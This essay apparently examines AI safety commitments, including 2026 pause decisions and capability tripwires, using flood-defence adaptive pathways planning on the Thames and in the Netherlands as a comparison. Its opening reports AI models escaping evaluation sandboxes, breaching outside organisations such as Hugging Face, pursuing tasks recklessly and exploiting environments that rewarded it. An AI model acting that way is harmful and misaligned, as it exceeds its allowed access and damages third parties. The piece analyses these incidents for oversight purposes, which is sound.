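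This failure happened during a capability evaluation, the kind of test that if-then commitments depend on. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. A company that looked for problems only among its customers would therefore have learned nothing about this danger until it had done harm. The failure is also a problem for the argument about small trials, because a test involving no customers damaged outside organizations.

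The failure first appeared in a smaller form. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert followed in June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. So OpenAI had the early, fairly harmless warning that iterative deployment relies on, and several weeks to use it. But iterative deployment also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns, and that assumption failed here.

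OpenAI may have missed warnings about other models partly because its monitoring concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on the largest training runs. It acknowledged in August that it had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI had acted on what it learned from the long-running model, and it published its encouraging account of that model on 20 July, in the same month as the breach.

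The investigation did uncover a cause that OpenAI could work on. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, The Next Web reported. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. If that is right, a developer can't count on another harmless failure before a serious one.

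Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic reported four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the outside systems were real.

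METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A shared record would let companies learn from each other's failures, so fewer would repeat them.

Companies responded differently to the incidents. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic announced its own delay in November.

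### Who decided to stop

**July and August.** Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then restored this work piece by piece. Managers appear to have decided on the halt on the spot. The Preparedness Framework had warned in 2025 that a model able to get past its restrictions could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, but its cybersecurity thresholds depended on a model's capabilities, so a breakout did not in itself require a halt.

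The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and the evidence about Astra, and only the second fell under the framework's rule for Critical models. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August. Earlier that week, one of its staff had already told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the breach as well. Most likely, managers chose the general pause, while the framework's rule triggered the narrower pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements.

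In August OpenAI also added a written if-then rule after learning from an incident in June, when an evaluation had continued after an alert. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they have a good reason to let it continue.

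**20 September to 1 October.** The 30-minute rule would at most have stopped the research model that had gained internet access. Managers chose the wider pause in training and evaluation. They also had to decide when to resume, because OpenAI said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Outsiders could not check whether the company had met that condition.

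On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company wanted to limit unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay was again the company's own judgement, but it is also a fairly good example of learning from use, since OpenAI had seen months earlier how a persistent model could cause problems.

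These pauses show that managers will sometimes accept a costly delay even when no written rule requires it. They don't show how often managers saw a similar warning and carried on, because companies rarely announce that. The public knows about the June alert only because a serious breach followed it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model's public release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and would limit employees' use of the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei thought the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorized actions, such as hacking, without better safeguards.

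Amodei also said Anthropic had recently paused releases of new models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In Johnson's account, he based this on the company's own judgement of its safeguards and did not cite a capability threshold in the RSP. He said Anthropic could extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will also experiment with a fixed two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train future ones, which would give staff some time to find problems even if tests had flagged none.

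In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others with weak safeguards continued. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway. Amodei said he wanted to show other companies that responsible practices were possible, and he favoured legislation that could require pauses across the industry. He also suggested that Anthropic would not let its competitors overtake it without responding.

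## How adaptive pathways planning works

Flood planners can't delay a rise in sea level, so they have to start work years before the water arrives. They also face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) uses Dutch scenarios in which the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, while the population falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. A planner who builds for only one of these futures may pay for unnecessary walls or leave people exposed to flooding. Under the paper's method, planners take a few early measures, set out several options for later, and watch for signs that it is time to choose.

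### Planning around assumptions

Much of the method comes from military planning. Around 1990 the US Army wanted to plan 30 years ahead, just as the Soviet Union was collapsing and forecasts based on past trends were becoming less useful. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the Army's existing plans, listing the assumptions behind them, and working out which could fail within the planning period.

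To find out what might change, the researchers told 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. The experts had to guess the Army's new role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. They asked about changes they thought plausible and important. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which drew attention to the Army's assumption that it would be.

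For each assumption that could fail, planners look for signposts, the events or readings that would show it failing. They also define shaping actions, which usually try to prevent the failure, and hedging actions, which prepare for it. Picnic organizers, for example, can't stop the rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves.

Royal Dutch/Shell did something similar when it was deciding whether to build a very expensive offshore gas platform. The project relied on gas prices staying high, but they could fall if relations with Moscow improved and Europe dropped its informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners watched for reformers who might bring this about, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, the company worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves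 for half their price six months earlier.

That story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, and one success is weak evidence that a planning method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan can't prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

The rule for deciding when to act matters most for pathways. An action can wait if the planner expects a warning before an assumption fails, early enough for the action to take effect. It can also wait if there will be no warning but the action would work quickly once the assumption had failed. Any other action is a candidate for starting now.

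RAND, the research institute where Dewar worked, developed these ideas further for the Dutch government. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) set out a process that Warren Walker and two colleagues published in 2001 as a general method called adaptive policymaking. In the new process, planners choose a critical value, or trigger, for each signpost and prepare a response to carry out when the signpost reaches it. The response might defend the basic plan, correct it or take advantage of an opportunity. RAND also wanted planners to state the limits of their analysis and to reassess the whole policy if events went beyond them.

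This gave planners one basic plan with contingencies, but Haasnoot and colleagues point out that it gave them little help in deciding how to sequence measures.

### Mapping the options

To fill that gap, Haasnoot and colleagues combined adaptive policymaking with a technique for mapping sequences of measures over time. They tried the combined method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies fresh water to much of the Netherlands in dry periods, but they simplified the case heavily and used it only as an illustration.

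Planners first define success in measurable terms. For the lake, this meant that over the next 100 years there would be no floods, a water shortage no more than about once every ten years, and no harm to nature. Planners then work out what would happen in each scenario under the existing policy. Where that policy would fall short, they list measures that could help and estimate when each would stop being enough.

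Haasnoot and colleagues call this point an adaptation tipping point, and its date the measure's "sell-by date". It is a threshold, like the river town's 5 metres, but every measure has its own, including measures that nobody has built yet. Their estimates for the lake's water supply included these:

| Measure | When it stops being enough | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the lake's level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
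| Raise the spring level by 0.1 m | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Some |
| Raise the spring level by 0.6 m and adapt the infrastructure | 2070–2090 | Some |
| Raise the spring level by 1.1 m and adapt the infrastructure | After 2100 | Higher |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Higher |

The dates came from expert judgement and early modelling. Planners don't need exact dates, but they do need a clear objective, because they can't estimate when a policy will fail unless officials specify how many shortages are acceptable. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years. Newer modelling showed that it might last about 50 years if the country accepted one shortage every ten years. The original dates had matched a much stricter standard, closer to one shortage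 every 100 years.

The planners then draw the possible sequences as something like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can transfer to another measure. Every complete route must meet the objectives. Planners remove routes that make little sense, such as those that start with the largest works, which the country may never need and could add later. A scorecard beside the map compares the routes' costs and side effects.

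People can agree on the map and still prefer different routes through it. In the lake example, someone who trusts government control might choose to manage water levels, while an environmentalist might prefer to move farming to suit the available water. Someone who believes in free markets might place more trust in better technology and hardier crops. All three could begin by using water more efficiently. The country could then raise the lake by 0.1 metres and decide later whether to raise it further or change crops.

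Postponing the choice is useful only if both options remain available. A large rise in the lake's level would not be necessary before about 2080, but buildings in the wrong places could make it impossible much sooner. The plan therefore needs rules about where people may build, as well as a list of immediate measures and indicators to monitor. The government could also fund research into the crops, and engineers replacing an old sluice could design the new one for a higher lake.

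### Setting the trigger

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, find the latest safe moment to decide by counting back from the tipping point by the lead time of the next measure. As in the river town, the trigger is the threshold minus both the change expected in that time and a margin for error. The town could estimate that change from the worst storm on record, but a coastal planner has to use a forecast of how fast the sea will rise during the work, and must recalculate the trigger when the forecast changes.

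Suppose a barrier is sufficient until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and replacing it takes 20 years. Ignoring the margin, the trigger is 44 centimetres if the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, because it will rise 16 centimetres during the work. At 15 millimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during the work, so the trigger drops to 30 centimetres.

Now suppose the planner has been expecting the sea to rise 8 millimetres a year but learns, when it has risen 35 centimetres, that the rate is really 15. At 8 millimetres a year, the planner would have had 11 more years to decide. At 15, the trigger is a rise of 30 centimetres, so the decision is already about three years late. Even if work starts that day, the sea will have risen 65 centimetres by the time the replacement is ready, and the old barrier will have been too low for about three years.

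The planner could have prevented this with a margin for error. Staying safe at the faster rate would have required a margin of 14 centimetres, lowering the original trigger from 44 centimetres to 30. But if the sea had kept rising at 8 millimetres a year, the new barrier would then have been ready more than 17 years before it was needed.

It may be cheaper to shorten the lead time. Suppose design, permits and buying land take eight of the 20 years, and the planner does them early. With only 12 years of construction left, the trigger would be 42 centimetres even at the faster rate. A planner who learned of the faster rate at 35 centimetres would still have more than four years to decide.

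Planners can therefore use weak evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading a trend by the chance that natural variation alone would produce a similar one. If the chance is under 5%, they call the signal strong, and it might justify a large investment. If the chance is between 5% and 25%, the signal is weak, but it may still be enough to begin preparations. They would also consider starting to build after only a weak signal if the work took 20 or 30 years and the consequences of being late were bad enough.

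Researchers at the University of Southampton point out that London's flood plan can work only if planners detect an acceleration in sea-level rise early enough to respond.

### Reviewing the plan

Planners revise the indicators and their critical values as they learn more, and scheduled reviews ensure that they check whether revisions are needed. The Dutch, for example, update their national plans every six years. Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), a guide for planners in New Zealand, also ties reviews to the indicator by adding a signal, a reading that comes before the trigger. Planners review whether they are still meeting their objectives when the indicator reaches the signal, and begin the next measures when it reaches the trigger.

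The interval between reviews affects how much margin for error planners need. If the barrier's planners checked the rate only every ten years, the sea could rise 15 centimetres before they noticed the acceleration. They would need either a larger margin or a rule to bring the review forward after unexpected readings.

The method shares features with both approaches to AI safety plans. Planners set out the options and triggers beforehand, but choose among the options and revise the trigger values as they learn. A trigger on a pathways map is less prescriptive than an if-then commitment, because planners who reach it must choose a next measure but usually have several to choose from.

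Monitoring is also more forward-looking than in iterative deployment. Haasnoot and colleagues want planners to check whether past measures worked and to watch for developments that will make the next measure necessary, so that they can carry it out in time.

The weakness of being free to revise is that a government that doesn't want to pay for a new barrier can adopt a more optimistic forecast or decide that more flooding is acceptable. Planners can make this harder by publishing their calculations, but the method can't prevent it. In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledged that any plan has to fit into a political process, which they considered itself a source of deep uncertainty.

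### What the method requires

Planners need a known link between the indicator and the harm, an indicator they can measure, and options that stay open.

The trigger formula works for the barrier because engineers know what 60 centimetres of sea-level rise would do to it, which gives them a threshold to start from. Planners can also use an indirect measure. Extreme river flows, for example, are too rare to show a trend quickly, so planners can watch the average flow instead, if they have good reason to think that extremes will change with it. The Army's planners had more trouble setting a threshold, because they thought the United Nations might take over America's peacekeeping role but found it hard to say how many UN missions would show that it had.

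An indicator must also give a clear reading early enough to be useful. Sea level and population change gradually, so planners can follow them fairly easily. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a real change can stay hidden for a long time.

The earliest indicator is often not the most persuasive. Flood damage convinces officials because it is what they are trying to prevent, but it tends to give a late signal, and it rises when people build more houses on low ground. Sea level usually gives an earlier signal but seems more remote from people's lives. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring several indicators together. Dewar and colleagues warn that an opponent may deliberately send false signals, a problem flood planners rarely have. They advise choosing signposts that are hard to fake.

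A decision that seems to be about one problem can rule out options for another. The Netherlands could protect the land around the IJsselmeer by letting the lake rise with the sea, so that excess water still drained out by gravity, or by keeping the lake at its present level and installing large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out every water supply measure that depended on a higher lake. Delay can also rule out options, because a barrier that takes 20 years to build won't be ready for a flood expected in ten.

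If one of these requirements is not met, planners may not be able to wait for a trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that when a measure has a long lead time and being late would be disastrous, planners may have to decide before they detect any signal.

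## What flood and coastal plans show about triggers

London has planned its tidal defences with pathways since 2012, and the Dutch government has used them in its national water plan since 2015. Both have revised their plans after monitoring, but neither has published a case in which an indicator reached a trigger and planners made the planned switch to another option. The lack of such a case is weak evidence against the method, because both plans are young and London's first big deadline is 2040.

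The available evidence varies in strength. Some findings rest on what planners have measured and done, some come only from models, and some are only the beliefs of the people running the plans.

### London's deadlines

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, wrote the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners. The plan covers 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. These people and homes depend on 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London.

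Downstream of the barrier, the walls have to hold back storm tides, which form when a North Sea storm coincides with a high tide. Upstream, they only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the Agency shuts the barrier when it forecasts anything higher. The two stretches therefore have different thresholds. The downstream threshold depends on the height of a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year.

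Upstream, the trigger is the number of times the barrier closes. Each closure blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the Agency wants no more than 50 a year on average. As the sea rises, more high tides will threaten the upstream walls and the barrier will have to close more often. If the walls were higher, the barrier could safely stay open for more of those tides.

The monitoring report for the ten-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), uses ten indicators:

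- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- how the barrier operates
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and deposition
- habitat
- social, cultural and commercial value
- attitudes to flood risk

Not all of these affect the deadlines. The habitat readings, for example, help the Agency decide how much new marsh to create in place of what the sea covers. The last indicator had a gap in 2021 because the pandemic forced the Agency to cancel its survey of the public.

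Staff check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The schedule has slipped a little, with the first full update planned for 2022 but finished in April 2023. The Agency had planned the 15-year review for 2025, and it added a summary of the monitoring to its web collection, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on 6 August 2026.

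The first check, in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The 2021 report gave 3.6 millimetres a year for 1990 to 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The reports cover different periods, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rise had slowed. The Agency judged that the sea was rising at about the rate it had originally projected.

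The barrier's closures were much harder to interpret. In the year from mid-2013, the Agency closed it 50 times, as many as the limit allows on average. It needed no more than ten closures in any of the next six years. A planner who had treated a single year's count as a trigger would have ordered higher walls in 2014, a decision that would soon have looked mistaken. The Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures over the barrier's whole life.

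It moved the upstream deadline anyway. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* give the new dates:

| Work to complete | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Decision on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
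| Chosen barrier option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of downstream defences | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |

Climate London's *Tackling flood risk* (2023) links the earlier upstream date to more frequent use of the barrier. The Agency had detected no such increase, so it must have moved the date because of closures it expected. The Agency's 2021 report cited two changes in the calculation, a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of today's spring tides (the largest regular tides). The Agency therefore acted on a revised forecast well before the indicator showed any change. This seems sensible for a slow, expensive job, but it means that the date could be wrong if the forecast is.

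The decision about the barrier moved for another reason. The Agency still expects the present barrier to be adequate until 2070, but it now allows more time for planning and approval, which has lengthened the time between decision and working barrier from 20 years to 30. The Agency also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15, so planning for the 2040 deadline has to start by 2030 at the latest. A plan can run late because people underestimated how long planning and approval would take, even if they forecast sea level accurately.

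In 2021 the Environment Agency thought that a better, lower estimate of present storm tides might allow a later date for the first downstream works. The 2023 update kept the date at 2040, and every date the Agency has changed so far has moved earlier. This doesn't prove that the Agency ignores evidence for delay, because other studies, including one on the allowance for waves, were still under way in 2021.

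The required wall heights stay the same when the deadlines change. Some upstream walls need to be about 50 centimetres higher by 2050, and if the sea rises faster than expected, they will need the same increase sooner. Owners can therefore design their walls without waiting for the next forecast.

### The price of waiting

In 2012 the Agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one downstream at Long Reach. The review found that the options were much closer in costs and benefits than the Agency had thought, so all seven remain open. The Agency will reassess them by 2030 and choose one by 2040. Whichever it chooses, it expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120.

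To keep all the options open, the Environment Agency needs rights to land for each until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It is searching two areas, of four and seven square kilometres, for possible barrier sites.

The Agency is also trying to make the present barrier last longer. It now closes the gates during some river floods to protect west London, but it plans to stop this for smaller floods by 2035. That would leave more closures for high tides, but flood risk in parts of west London will rise, and communities there will need other protection. The plan assumes that by 2040 forecasters will predict every high tide to within 20 centimetres. If they can't, the Agency will have to close the barrier as a precaution more often and may need to raise the upstream walls sooner.

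One indicator has already crossed a written limit. The Agency wants at least 98% of the fixed defences in their target condition, but the share fell from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% in 2021. The Agency responded by giving priority to repairs, which is ordinary maintenance rather than a switch of pathway. Repairs also depend on other people, because the Agency maintains only 12% of the defences, or 39% by length. In London it can use an 1879 law to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work.

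### The Dutch signal watchers

The Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and fresh water, has a standing Signal Group to warn when the plan needs attention. The group began with ten experts from research institutes. In their 2018 account of its design, Haasnoot and colleagues wanted signposts that officials could connect to their own decisions. For the storm surge barriers, they proposed counting the alarms that precede a closure as well as closures, because alarms are more frequent and should show a trend sooner.

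Some of the people consulted saw little need for this, since the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. The group's first warnings, about faster sea-level rise and heavier rain, led to more research but did not change the plan or speed it up. Insiders wrote this account, including one who worked on the Delta Commissioner's staff, so the modest result is more believable than a claim of major success would have been.

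River flows gave a stronger signal. *Advies Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma 2024* (Petersen, van ’t Klooster and Schasfoort, 2024) reported that low flows in ten rivers in north-west Europe had fallen sharply since 1950, mainly after 1996, while high flows showed no upward trend. The Rhine's average summer flow already seemed to be at or below the bottom of the range expected for 2050 in a dry scenario. Part of the fall in low flows may come from people taking more water upstream, so the group advised the programme to investigate the cause and consider starting freshwater measures earlier. The group did not identify a trigger that the Rhine had reached.

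The group also looked at sudden changes, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. One disputed Danish estimate put the tipping point between 2025 and 2095, a range too wide to be much use for setting a deadline. Petersen and colleagues asked for more intensive, permanent monitoring of such dangers. This may help, but Haasnoot and colleagues had warned that an abrupt change is less likely to give a signal.

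### Giving up the map

The Dutch government ran a six-year research programme on sea-level rise of between half a metre and five metres. Its researchers started with pathways but dropped them because there were so many possible end states, and so many routes to them, that the overall picture became too complex to follow. They used timelines instead, which mark when decisions are due.

ENW, an advisory network of flood-safety experts, reviewed these timelines in *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026). It called them a good step forward but found that the researchers had not always justified the lead times. The researchers mentioned that sea level could rise faster but did not systematically work out how this would change the dates. ENW also suggested that the time needed for public debate may matter more than the time needed to build.

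This is awkward for the method, since much of it was developed in the Netherlands. The map worked for one simplified lake but not for a country. That failure is stronger evidence against drawing every route than against using triggers, which the programme kept in another form.

The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter to parliament about the finished programme, gives limits in metres of sea-level rise. Pumps will have to replace gravity drainage at 0.4 metres for IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, and at 0.8 to 1 metre for the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. A new climate scenario changes the year when the sea is expected to reach these limits, but not the limits themselves. The researchers chose this approach in 2019 because scientists update the scenarios so often.

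The ministry expects to replace the Maeslant barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges, between 2070 and 2100. The sea may be about 70 centimetres higher by then, but the deciding factor is the barrier's age. Planners who tracked only sea level would therefore have the wrong indicator for one of their largest decisions.

### The 2026 review

HHNK, a regional water authority, reports in *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions* that the second six-yearly review of the Delta Programme began in mid-2023 and forms the basis of the programme for 2027. The Delta Programme had reported that all eight of its areas already expected to adjust their strategies. On 7 September 2026, the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the review to the infrastructure minister and said that carrying on as before was not an option.

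DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) gives the main recommendations. Spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing should rise from about 1% of GDP (just over €11 billion a year) to at least 2%. The country needs new pumps at IJmuiden, costing around €2 billion, and later on the Afsluitdijk. It should start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, at least 44 years before the ministry expects to need the replacement. Farmers in some areas may have to change their crops as the water turns saltier.

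Only seven months earlier, ENW had written that people generally expected the current strategy to last more than 40 years. The two views are compatible because the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat still thinks the present approach to flood safety can technically cope with at least 3 metres of sea-level rise, given enough space, sand and money, but fresh water, drainage and land use come under pressure much sooner.

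Verdaas also wants the IJsselmeer to hold more water for dry summers. This is the closest either country has come to a trigger followed by the planned next step. The programme included raising the lake's level among its long-term options in 2018, the Signal Group reported falling river flows in 2024, and Verdaas recommended storing more water in 2026. But this is a recommendation, and nobody had published a river flow at which more water would have to be stored.

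The drought may have mattered as much as the monitoring. That summer the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years and the government declared a water shortage. Verdaas said the extremes had "once again rubbed our noses in the facts". A scheduled review, a measured trend and the drought all supported the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell which of them persuaded people.

### Triggers that residents choose

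Some smaller places have tried to agree on triggers with residents. In *A local coastal adaptation pathway* (2014), Jon Barnett and colleagues worked on a plan with people in Lakes Entrance, a low-lying town in the Australian state of Victoria. The plan's later steps depend on effects that residents would notice, such as more frequent flooding. Such triggers are persuasive, but like flood damage, they tend to come late.

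In Hawke's Bay, on New Zealand's North Island, panels that included residents recommended pathways for the coast in 2018. The councils left the detailed triggers to a later stage. Agreeing on a sequence of measures is probably easier before anyone has said when the first payment is due. Both cases are evidence that residents and officials can draw up a pathway together, but not that a council will carry out an unpopular step, such as moving homes, when the trigger is reached.

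### Can planners see the signal in time?

Frequent small floods might warn planners that big ones are about to become common. New Zealand researchers tested this idea with a model of six tide gauges. They assumed that a community would have to change course once five floods in ten years reached a height now expected about once a century. Their trigger was five floods in ten years at a lower height, which now has a 5% chance of being reached in any year. An early signal used a still lower height, with an 18% chance.

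The researchers combined past storm tides with projections of sea-level rise under three emissions scenarios. Across all sites and scenarios, the median ten-year period began in 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold.

The two dates are 11 years apart, but a council could get much less notice because each date is the start of a decade in which the five floods would occur. If it waited for the fifth flood, it might not reach its trigger until about 2053, a year before the decade it was trying to avoid. It could act after two or three floods, but it would then risk building too early. Neither choice would leave enough time for a project like the Thames Barrier, which had a 30-year lead time.

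The researchers had high confidence (80%) that the early signal would come before the threshold, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would. They found it difficult to design a trigger that would reliably come in time without coming decades too soon, and recommended adding social and economic signs, such as insurers withdrawing cover. Their results assume that storms will behave as they have in the past.

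A trigger that suits one coast may fail on another. When the researchers applied the New Zealand rules to Zanzibar and to Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter far more than storms, the early signal was already occurring and communities would have little time to prepare. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges are large, everything came later and the warning periods overlapped more.

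Natural variation also complicates monitoring in practice. The Environment Agency found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it could not rule out chance as the cause. Pooling data from several rivers helped the Dutch because a wet year on one river has less effect on the combined result.

Planners had already started monitoring when *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* found no established criteria for judging signposts in advance. The paper proposed that each signpost should be relevant and observable, and that a set of signposts should be complete but no larger than necessary.

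### Do agencies act on written triggers?

American environmental agencies have more experience of triggers than flood planners do. Many practise adaptive management, adjusting how they manage a forest or river as they monitor the results. In *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz described triggers that work much like if-then commitments. They saw these triggers as a way to hold agencies to their promises, because an agency that promises only to "adapt" can always claim to be doing so.

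In *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies* (2016), Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl analysed the federal court opinions on adaptive management published up to the start of 2015. The judges found plans that lacked clear objectives, lacked monitoring thresholds, or did not define what the agency would do when it reached a threshold. Fischman and Ruhl called such plans "AM-lite". Courts overturned some of them, so an outside body can force an agency to write a proper trigger.

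Lawsuits are a skewed sample because people rarely sue over a plan that works. The study also covers only how agencies write their plans, not how often an agency with a clear trigger acts once the trigger is reached, which is what flood planners would most like to know.

### How strong the evidence is

| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews lead planners to change deadlines | Outcomes |
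| Planners can detect slow changes in average sea level and summer river flow | Outcomes |
| Agencies often write plans without usable triggers | Outcomes, from court cases |
| Counting small floods can give early warning of frequent large ones | Models only |
| The present Dutch approach to flood safety can cope with at least 3 metres of sea-level rise | Models only |
| Waiting for better information gives better value than building early | Asserted by practitioners |
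| Planners will switch options when they reach a trigger | Asserted by practitioners |

The Environment Agency says its approach allows it to "implement the most cost-effective solutions at the right time", which is plausible. But nobody has compared the Thames with a similar estuary whose planners chose one barrier in 2012 and started building. The savings from waiting also have to cover the cost of decades of monitoring and of holding land for barriers that London may never build.

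## Whether triggers can be written before a capability is understood

Coastal planners knew what a flood was long before they wrote a trigger for one. AI developers often have to write triggers for abilities that no model has yet shown. A sceptic can argue that nobody can do this well:

1. A usable trigger needs a concept of the dangerous capability, an indicator that tracks it, a value on that indicator at which to act, and a link between the capability and harm.
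2. Before the capability exists, at least one of these is missing.
3. A trigger with a part missing is either vague or wrong.
4. Triggers written before a capability exists are therefore vague or wrong.

The river town had all four parts. It knew what flooding was, it had a gauge, it could calculate the figure of 3.7 metres, and it had seen what the water did to its streets at 5 metres.

David Collingridge described a broader version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong. His advice is closer to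 iterative deployment than to if-then commitments.

An if-then commitment is an attempt to get round Collingridge's dilemma. The developer decides early, while that is still easy, but the decision takes effect only when evidence of danger arrives. This works only if the developer can describe that evidence beforehand, which sceptics think is impossible.

### Describing a danger in advance

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, made a careful attempt to do so. He mostly avoided imagining entirely new powers. Instead, he asked what would happen if a model matched a particular kind of human expert and many people could run copies of it. He proposed six tripwires:

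| What the model can do | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | A human expert adviser |
| Help moderately resourced states develop far more damaging weapons | A well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |
| Strengthen such a state's cyber operations | The best intelligence services |
| Find and exploit valuable software flaws much faster | The existing rate of discovery |
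| Make professional persuasion much cheaper | The existing cost of, say, changing one vote |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | A top company's research teams, or the pace of 2022–2024 |

This gives the sceptic a concept for each item. Nobody had built an AI weapons adviser in 2024, but people knew roughly what human advisers could do. For tasks where a model might far exceed human ability, such as finding software flaws, Karnofsky used a measurable rate.

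Researchers can also test part of the link to harm before the model exists. Karnofsky suggested running the laboratory trial for novices with a human expert, instead of a model, advising some of them remotely. If the expert's help makes little difference, a model that merely matches the expert is probably less dangerous than people feared. If the novices do well, researchers have evidence for the link and a benchmark for later models. One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

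Karnofsky admitted that other links on his list were weaker. Defenders can also use a model that finds software flaws, since it helps them patch those flaws, so the overall effect is uncertain. He found it hard to quantify the damage from a manipulated election. When he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats.

A trigger could also describe a capability accurately and still be wrong about the harm a few years later, because the link between the two may no longer hold. Karnofsky left out fraud because banks would probably respond to early cases before the losses became too large. He also noted that tighter controls on DNA synthesis might reduce the biological danger without any change in the models.

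### Biological weapons and the missing indicator

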